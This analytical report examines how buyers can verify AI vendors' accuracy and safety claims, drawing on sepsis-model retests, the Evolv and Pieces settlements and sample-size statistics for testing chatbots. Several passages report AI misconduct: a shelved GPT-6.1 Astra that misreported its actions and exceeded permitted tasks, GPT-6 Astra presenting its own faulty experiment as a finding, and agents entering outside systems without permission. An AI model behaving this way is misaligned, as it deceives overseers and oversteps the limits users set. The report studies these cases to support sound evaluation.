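Even a buyer who understands the subject may not get an answer. Vendors told the cities that information was proprietary, including how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), drawing on an earlier version of the same study, reports that some vendors deflected questions or stopped replying to emails. One city employee explained that vendors are willing to walk away from a contract because they can easily sell the product to another city.

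Some vendors refuse to disclose information during tenders too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for AI translation software when one vendor declared its accuracy figure proprietary. The agency therefore could not compare that system's performance with the others'.

The consequences for a vendor that refuses to answer a city's questions depend on who has authority inside the city. One city's policy required an AI review before any purchase and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer, the IT director cancelled the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Colleagues who wanted a new tool often saw the review as an obstacle.

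Buyers do not necessarily learn more after they sign a contract. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still working well, but the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff had to develop their own metrics. Four of the 19 employees in Johnson and colleagues' study had evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. Making the vendor responsible would mean less work for the city, but the vendor would then have to disclose results that might lose it the contract.

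Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards when they cannot assess the product. These certificates mostly concern the vendor's organisation rather than the product.

### Forms as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet's main value is in starting a conversation. They do not conclude that it has failed or that vendors act in bad faith. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". That answer gives too little detail to assess, but a city could use it to ask who reviews the outputs, how many they check and how often they overrule the system.

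An agency employee described how this can work. The vendor "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the agency was not trying to catch it out, so it did its best with the form, though its answer was imperfect. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the form kept the two sides talking and let them improve the system step by step. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a vendor of autonomous drones was open about the system's limitations and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

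In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, who co-wrote the FactSheet study, advises agencies to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, not by whether it proves the product's quality. Dotan advises vendors to use the form to show that they are willing to share more as the relationship develops.

This is good advice for a buyer that has time to talk and someone who knows what to ask. A vendor may reveal things in a meeting that it would not put in a public registry. But many of the cities that depend most on vendors' answers lack the expertise for such a conversation. In a tender, separate conversations with five vendors could also produce answers that are hard to compare, and any promises would still have to go into the contract.

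The evidence for the conversational approach is also thin. It consists mainly of interviews with people who chose to join the coalition, and nobody compared agencies that followed up on vague answers with agencies that did not. The results for the forms have the same selection bias. Vendors outside the coalition may disclose even less, although vendors may write more in a confidential bid than on a form that competitors can read.

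The authors warn the coalition against certifying products based on the forms alone. In their interviews, they asked about a scheme that would award vendors badges for the quality of their completed forms, which could easily favor the company with the best writer.

### Missing answers and false ones

Kuehnert and colleagues read the forms but did not test the products, so their results show that vendors disclose little but do not show that they exaggerate. A vendor can leave out its failure rate without lying about it. The phrase "high accuracy" commits the vendor to very little, and "90% response accuracy" may be true. Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor the interviewers checked whether vendors with bolder claims won more contracts.

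Of these studies, *Spending wisely* comes closest to providing evidence of false claims. Machirori and Studman heard that vendors sometimes exaggerate how widely used and successful their tools are, and get away with it because councils rarely share information. The paper gives no examples or numbers, so this is only a reason to look further. Councils could easily check such claims by telephoning the supposed customers.

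Buyers could, in principle, treat a missing figure as a bad sign. Suppose four vendors have true safe-response rates of 98%, 95%, 90% and 85%, and buyers assume that any vendor that stays silent is average, at 92%. The best two vendors gain by publishing their figures. Buyers then lower their estimate for the two silent ones to 87.5%, so the vendor at 90% publishes too, and only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

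Unravelling has clearly not gone very far, since 21 of 39 forms contain no performance results. The interviews suggest that this is because many buyers do not notice a missing figure, or notice it and buy anyway, and because vendors have other reasons to withhold results. The city that refused to accept "proprietary" as an answer did what the theory requires of buyers, but it is a small part of a vendor's market.

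Unravelling also works only if the published figures are true. If nobody checks them, the vendor at 85% can write 95%. This is a problem for proposals to make disclosure compulsory, such as the Federation of American Scientists' recommendation that US states require AI fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. The GovAI Coalition reviews forms mainly for completeness, not accuracy. A state that did the same would get fewer blank answers but might get more false ones. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a December 2025 OMB memorandum on unbiased AI lets vendors evaluate themselves, so federal agencies could face a similar risk.

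Vendors can already lose sales by answering honestly. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study required officials to make a reasonable effort to avoid AI that infringes intellectual property. A vendor of generative AI told the city that this requirement ruled it out. City staff then wondered whether their standards were too high or the technology was too risky to use. A less candid competitor could have claimed to comply, and the city would have had little means of checking the claim.

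## AI product claims that were retested or investigated

In medicine, researchers have been able to test some vendors' claims because hospitals record what happens to each patient. Researchers can compare an AI system's predictions with those outcomes, then compare the results with the vendor's figures.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

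Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the claimed accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

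Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This reasonably answers the complaint about false alarms, but AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That could be useful if a hospital could handle 38 alerts for every such patient.

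Epic and the researchers measured different things, which better explains the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and the two sides disagreed about the definition.

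Epic's figure could therefore be accurate by the company's own measure and still mislead a hospital that wanted a warning before its doctors suspected anything. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor was already treating the infection. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), evaluated the model using only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment, and found that it did no better than chance.

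Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. At least one test matched the top of Epic's range, but a hospital could not have known whether it would get a similar result without testing the model on its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In a video meeting, Epic told researchers that the new version had achieved an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and got 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. This time Epic's claim was about right, if anything slightly low. The old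 version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites.

The model's measured performance still depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently in another health system, so that its scores could not influence doctors. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

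A hospital can also learn little from a good AUROC about how much work the alerts will cause. In the four-system study, with the second version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin in the next 12 hours.

Even the 60% figure is generous, because it leaves out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there.

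The second version shows that a vendor can fix a product after outsiders criticise it, although the studies cannot prove that the criticism prompted the fix. But hospitals have been slow to switch. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Epic's other models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's models, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. The table compares Epic's AUROC figures with the averages from those studies, which helps show whether the sepsis model was an exception.

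| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Every outside figure is lower than Epic's, though two are lower by only 0.01. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care fell short of Epic's reported ranges. The model for missed appointments had a larger shortfall than the one for readmission, but the researchers could not make the same comparison because Epic had published no margin of error for the missed-appointments model.

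Some of the shortfall comes from testing the models on unusual patients. The readmission model scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 on ordinary inpatients at three Duke University hospitals, about what Epic reported. It scored only 0.51 on patients receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital, which pulled the average down. The end-of-life model scored 0.82 on older adults in general but 0.71 and 0.73 on cancer patients, whose risks are probably more alike and so harder to rank. Even so, a cancer clinic that relied on Epic's figure of 0.89 would have got a lower score than it expected.

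These comparisons come closest to the direct test proposed earlier, but they don't include losing vendors, so they can't separate general optimism from the winner's curse. Competition between rival sepsis models may have had little to do with the gap, because hospitals get Epic's model from the company that already supplies their records system. Even without rivals, a vendor can overstate its accuracy by testing at a few sites with a convenient definition.

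### Radiology products with a CE mark

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products that help radiologists interpret scans, and found none for 64 of them. Medical devices need the CE mark before vendors can sell them in the EU.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the exercise with 173 products and papers published up to March 2023:

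| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of an effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers written and funded independently of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

The last figure for 2023 covers only the papers added since the first survey.

Much of the improvement came from older products. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%. The paper's percentages imply that only about half of the 88 newly listed products had any evidence. A hospital that buys a new product therefore still has a good chance of finding no published study of it.

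A vendor's claims may be true even if no published papers support them. EU rules require vendors to provide clinical evidence for certification, but the public cannot see it. In the 2021 survey, about a third of the products were in the lowest risk class, where vendors certify their own products. Van Leeuwen and colleagues noticed that similar products were sometimes in different classes, so one vendor might have faced an outside audit while a competitor did not. They expected a stricter regulation, due to apply from May 2021, to move most products into classes that require an outside audit.

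A published paper also does not prove that a claim is true. The surveys did not compare the papers' results with vendors' advertising, and vendors helped write or fund more than half of the newer papers. A count of papers would have made Epic's first sepsis model look well supported, even though several of those papers found that it worked badly.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

It is harder for a school to check how well a weapon scanner works than for a hospital to check sepsis predictions, because few pupils bring weapons and the school may never learn about the weapons the scanner misses.

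Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to screen people for weapons. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, accused the company of making false claims about the scanners. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, faster and more accurately than metal detectors. It also claimed that schools would save 70% on labour. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

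Evolv may have been able to keep either of its two main promises, but not both at once. At a low sensitivity, the scanner ignores water bottles but misses knives, and raising the sensitivity increases both detections and false alarms. If a 50% false alarm rate means that half of the pupils without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 pupils would have to check about 500 of them every morning, which would quickly use up the promised savings. Buyers comparing scanners therefore need the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

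Evolv's advice to schools also undermined its marketing. In 2023 it introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but said the scanners would still miss some, false alarms would increase, and schools might need extra staff. It suggested conveyor belts for diverting harmless items, which the FTC said made the system more like a cheaper metal detector.

#### The report that Evolv called independent

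The FTC also accused Evolv of misrepresenting a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv had advertised the centre's report as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

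If this is true, the report was worse than no evidence, because it gave schools a reason to stop checking. A vendor may have good reasons to help with a test, for example to explain how to set up the scanner, but removing bad results is much harder to defend. A school that read only the final report could not have noticed that results were missing. Repeat tests like those in Gujarat might have revealed them.

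#### The right to leave, and the customers who stayed

Evolv agreed to stop making misleading claims about its scanners, including claims about test results. It also had to tell certain schools that they could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Those contracts typically lasted several years and gave the schools no right to leave early.

All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but one objected to the cancellations. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the section of the law the FTC used lets it obtain orders against misconduct but not rewrite contracts. She pointed out that Evolv could otherwise have charged a school that left early all its remaining fees, so freeing schools from those fees was much like giving them a refund. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the FTC could not obtain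 refunds under that section.

Ferguson thought the remedy was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful. In his view, Evolv might still be breaking the law by enforcing contracts it had won through deception, and the FTC could order it to stop. Schools would not get back what they had already paid.

Both positions leave buyers with a fairly weak remedy. Even on Ferguson's view, a vendor in Evolv's position keeps the money it has already received and loses only future payments from customers who leave.

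Many customers apparently wanted to stay with Evolv. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes strong loyalty among schools and venues, including Disney and American football stadiums, which reported high satisfaction and successful detections. It also quotes NYU professor Rachel Greenstadt, who called the scanners' abilities impressive but saw "a big gap between the promises and the reality".

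The loyal customers may be right that the scanners are useful, even if they are not as good as the vendor claimed. But their satisfaction is weak evidence about detection rates, because they rarely hear about the weapons the scanners miss. Replacing the scanners would also cost money and might force a school to explain to parents why it had bought them.

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the AI makes up. It also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, according to Healthcare Dive, which is the same limit as a percentage.

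In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. Paxton alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It also said that the agreement contained no evidence of risk to the public, and that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations.

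The figure is hard to trust, even if everyone at Pieces believed it, because of the method the company describes. A system picks summaries at random, and a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A doctor then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects the errors but, as described, does not check the summaries that the second AI passes.

Suppose the second AI checks 100,000 summaries and the doctor confirms one severe hallucination, for a measured rate of 1 in 100,000. If the second AI catches only one severe hallucination in ten, there were about ten, and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. About 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination at the lower rate, and about 540 at the higher rate.

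Doctors would have to read many unflagged summaries to find out how much the second AI misses. Confirming the advertised rate directly would take roughly 300,000 summaries without one severe error. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", and on whether Pieces counted errors before or after the doctor corrected them.

The settlement included no fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses. After one year, it can ask to end the agreement.

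According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, Pieces does not have to explain its figures if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its claims. An audit could be better for a hospital than an explanation because the auditor could check the unflagged summaries, which no hospital could easily do alone. But Pieces would choose and pay the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did with theirs before the trial. An explanation at least lets a hospital spot weaknesses, such as the unread summaries, for itself.

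### How regulators and researchers find their cases

Evolv and Pieces both settled, so no trial tested the allegations. Both cases concerned advertising, not bids, and a vendor that makes false statements in a bid may be liable under other rules.

Even if every allegation were true, the two cases could not show how common overstatement is, because regulators investigate companies they already suspect. If regulators investigated five of 1,000 vendors selling AI to public bodies and found that all five had exaggerated, the public record would look the same whether none of the other vendors had exaggerated or 500 had. Retests by researchers are somewhat better evidence, since researchers often choose a product because many hospitals use it. But researchers may also prefer to test products they doubt, and journal editors may be more interested in failures than confirmations.

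It is just as hard to tell whether competition caused the overstatement. Evolv compared itself with metal detectors, which are cheaper, so it had a reason to exaggerate its advantages. But a company with no rivals would still want to persuade schools to buy something they could do without. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of vendors' claims in markets with many and few competitors, or follow the same vendor as competitors arrive, and none of the cases here allows either comparison.

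### Investigations of the leading AI developers

In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Both companies had recently disclosed or faced reports of AI agents getting into outside computer systems without permission.

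The subpoenas ran to more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials are the most relevant to overpromising because the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what their own staff knew. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that the FTC has found a false claim. Ferguson, who defended the Evolv settlement as a commissioner, now chairs the agency.

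On 14 October, the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, eight US states separately sued OpenAI. They accuse it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety while exposing children to harm, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They also say OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Florida had already sued in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*.

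OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. Many of them concern harm, which a chatbot can cause even if its developer never overstated its safety. To judge whether OpenAI overpromised, a court would have to compare what the company said about safety with what its own tests had found.

### Voluntary safety commitments

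Sixteen AI developers signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to search for dangerous behaviour, to report their models' limitations, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

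Wang and colleagues relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so their results don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company that kept the others without saying so would get no credit for them. Companies also have good reason to say little about security. Scores could be too high as well, because a company could earn a point for a safeguard that works badly.

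The scores therefore measure disclosure more than conduct, much like the scores Kuehnert and colleagues gave to vendors' forms. The six highest-scoring companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and were among the first to sign. They may have kept their promises better than the others or just published more.

Some promises were also too vague to break. For example, the companies promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to have done. Other promises did not suit every company that signed, since some develop few models of their own and have few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of success, apply only to companies they fit, and require each company to publish what it did.

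### The model that OpenAI did not release

Developers sometimes disclose bad results. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its users and developers intend).

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also tried to use outside tools when doing so could create safety risks.

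OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model anyway. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Customers would probably have noticed that improvement sooner than an occasional false report about what the model had done.

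This case shows that competition doesn't always push vendors to hide bad results, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI was under close scrutiny after earlier incidents with its agents, and it had so many users that someone would probably have noticed the problems soon after release. Hiding them was therefore riskier for OpenAI than it might be for a start-up bidding for a city's chatbot contract.

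OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. Its decision is good evidence that the standard was strict enough to stop at least one release. But a customer choosing among the models OpenAI did release would still need someone else to test their safety.

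## How buyers and auditors can test a safety claim

Before testing a claim such as "99% safe", the buyer and vendor have to agree on what counts as a failure, which questions matter, which version of the system the claim covers, how many failures are acceptable and how sure the buyer needs to be.

### Making the claim testable

A testable claim about the housing chatbot might read, "When residents send questions to the housing office, version 3.2 gives unsafe advice less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence."

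"Unsafe advice" could mean an answer that might cause a tenant who followed it to lose money, a benefit or a home. Without a definition, the vendor might count only invented facts, while the city also counts an answer that leaves out an appeal deadline. A chatbot could avoid giving unsafe advice by refusing every question and telling residents to phone the office, so the city should also require it to answer a minimum share of questions.

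A single figure can mislead even when everyone agrees on its definition. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns buyers that accuracy is not the same as precision (the share of a system's alerts that are right) or recall (the share of real cases it finds). If 1% of messages to the housing office are urgent, a tool that flags no messages is 99% accurate but misses every urgent one.

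The questions should be a random sample of those residents have asked, because staff tend to write clearer questions than residents do. The version should cover the underlying model, the vendor's instructions to it, the documents it searches and any filters, since changing any of these can change the answers.

The two sides should set the threshold before anyone sees a result. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a similar form for claims about advanced models. The developer states that the model reliably does a certain thing in a certain context, and an outside verifier uses cases it controls to decide whether that is true. An independent body sets the minimum thresholds so that the developer and verifier cannot agree on easier ones. The verifier also publishes the outcome even if the model fails, which would make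 it harder for a vendor to have bad results removed, as the FTC alleged Evolv did.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a chatbot answers n randomly chosen questions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

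The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the test needs 25% more cases:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean cases needed | If reviewers catch 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 75 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 375 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 375,000 |

The last row shows the rate that Pieces advertised. One person working full time would need about nine years to read 375,000 summaries at three minutes each, so a vendor is likely to rely on an automated checker.

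Buyers and auditors can estimate a checker's catch rate by planting known errors. If the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. At 71%, the test would need about 420,000 clean cases. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

Reviewers can also mark safe answers as unsafe by mistake. If they do this with 1% of safe answers, a perfect chatbot will appear only 99% safe. A second reviewer should therefore check the answers marked unsafe, and preferably some of those marked safe too.

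#### When a few failures are acceptable

A test that allows no failures can reject vendors whose claims are true. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would answer 300 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. With a longer test of 3,000 questions, the city could accept up to 20 unsafe answers and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. The same chatbot would pass that test about 92% of the time.

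A shorter test may be inconclusive. With 1,000 questions, four or fewer failures would support a claimed rate below 1%, and 16 or more would be good evidence against it, but 5 to 15 would be weak evidence either way. The city should therefore decide before testing whether the vendor must prove the claim or the city must disprove it. Ten failures, for example, would be enough to reject the claim under the first rule but not under the second.

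#### Comparing two vendors

The number of questions needed to tell two vendors apart depends mostly on the gap between them:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as its power. The city needs about 1,060 questions per vendor to tell 92% from 95%, and about 3,800 to tell 93.5% from 95%, a gap half as large.

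A live demonstration with ten questions is nearly useless for distinguishing a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly from one that answers 92% correctly. The first would answer all ten correctly 60% of the time, and the second 43% of the time.

The city needs fewer questions if it gives both chatbots the same ones, since both tend to fail the hard ones. If both fail three questions in every 100, about 610 questions are enough to tell 92% from 95%. Even after a good test, the winner's score will be slightly too high on average because of the winner's curse.

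#### When the cases are not independent

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one ten times. If failures on versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions carry about as much information as roughly 180 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%, instead of 0.3%.

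An overall rate can also hide a problem in a small group. If 2% of the city's 3,000 test questions are in Spanish, only 60 questions test the chatbot in Spanish. Even if it answers all 60 safely, its failure rate in Spanish could be as high as 5%.

The city can sometimes learn more from a small test by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose that only questions about an imminent eviction can lead to the worst kind of failure, and that these make up 1 in 1,000 of all questions. Testing 300 of them without such a failure would put the failure rate among eviction questions below 1%, and so below 1 in 100,000 overall. This test is a thousand times smaller than a random sample of all questions would need to be, but it works only if the city is right that other questions can't lead to the same kind of failure. The city could check that with a smaller random sample of the other questions,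 though not to the same standard.

### Tests on the buyer's own cases

Vendors often point to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that make models easy to compare. The research group Epoch AI instead tests models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons benchmark scores can mislead: many benchmarks compare a model with earlier models rather than with people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

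Some benchmarks also have flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four provided too little information for a verdict.

In its October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected or sent back all the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

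The gap was wider in the next round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard. A buyer who relied on the index might have chosen between the two on price and bought the one that was weaker at this kind of work.

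The gap does not mean that Fable 5.2 would be the better housing chatbot. Epoch's tasks involve research and design, and there are only about a dozen, so a few could account for much of the gap. A city would learn more by testing the models on its own questions, which are also easier to collect in large numbers.

A central agency can test vendors' claims for many public bodies, so that each doesn't have to build its own test. This spreads the cost across buyers and lets the agency keep staff who know how to run a test. Chile's national digital agency has set up an internal "sandbox", a separate environment in which it checks vendors' claims before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. So far, this example shows only that a government can set up such a service. It would be useful to know how many claims the agency has found to be wrong and whether buyers acted on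 the results.

#### How vendors can tune to a test

Hidden questions work only if the vendor hasn't seen them, and the vendor can usually record any that a buyer sends to a chatbot on the vendor's servers. If 30% of the questions leak and the vendor fixes every failure on them without improving anything else, a chatbot with a true safe-response rate of 92% would score 94.4%. The city should keep a reserve of unused questions and be suspicious if a system does much better on the old ones.

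A buyer could ask the vendor not to record the test, or could run the system where the vendor cannot watch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend secure environments that stop a developer from seeing or influencing an auditor's tests. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

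A vendor can also supply a better system for the test than the one it will deliver, for instance by using a more expensive model or having staff secretly correct answers. The city can guard against this by repeating some of the questions after delivery, ideally from ordinary residents' accounts.

A vendor that can retake a test may eventually pass by luck, just as it can by applying to several certifiers. The city should therefore limit the number of attempts and count all of them.

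#### Paid trials

A trial shows the city how the system handles questions as they arrive, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Paying vendors for the trial makes it easier for small ones to take part and gives the city a reason to ask for proper access. If the city pays three vendors $10,000 each before it awards a $1 million contract, the trial adds 3% to the cost.

Suppose the housing office receives 200 suitable questions a week. In six weeks, it could put 1,200 questions to all three chatbots, which is enough to detect a difference between 92% and 95%. Staff would continue to answer residents themselves and would see the chatbots' answers only afterwards, much as Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model without showing its scores to doctors. This protects residents from bad advice and prevents the chatbots from influencing the answers the city uses to judge them.

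A trial still has some of the weaknesses of a test. Vendors know they are being tested and may give the trial more attention than they will give the contract. A six-week trial in summer may also include few questions about heating. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends starting with low-risk pilots, which are a sensible way to gain experience, but a system that answers questions about opening hours well may still handle questions about evictions badly.

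### Retesting after updates

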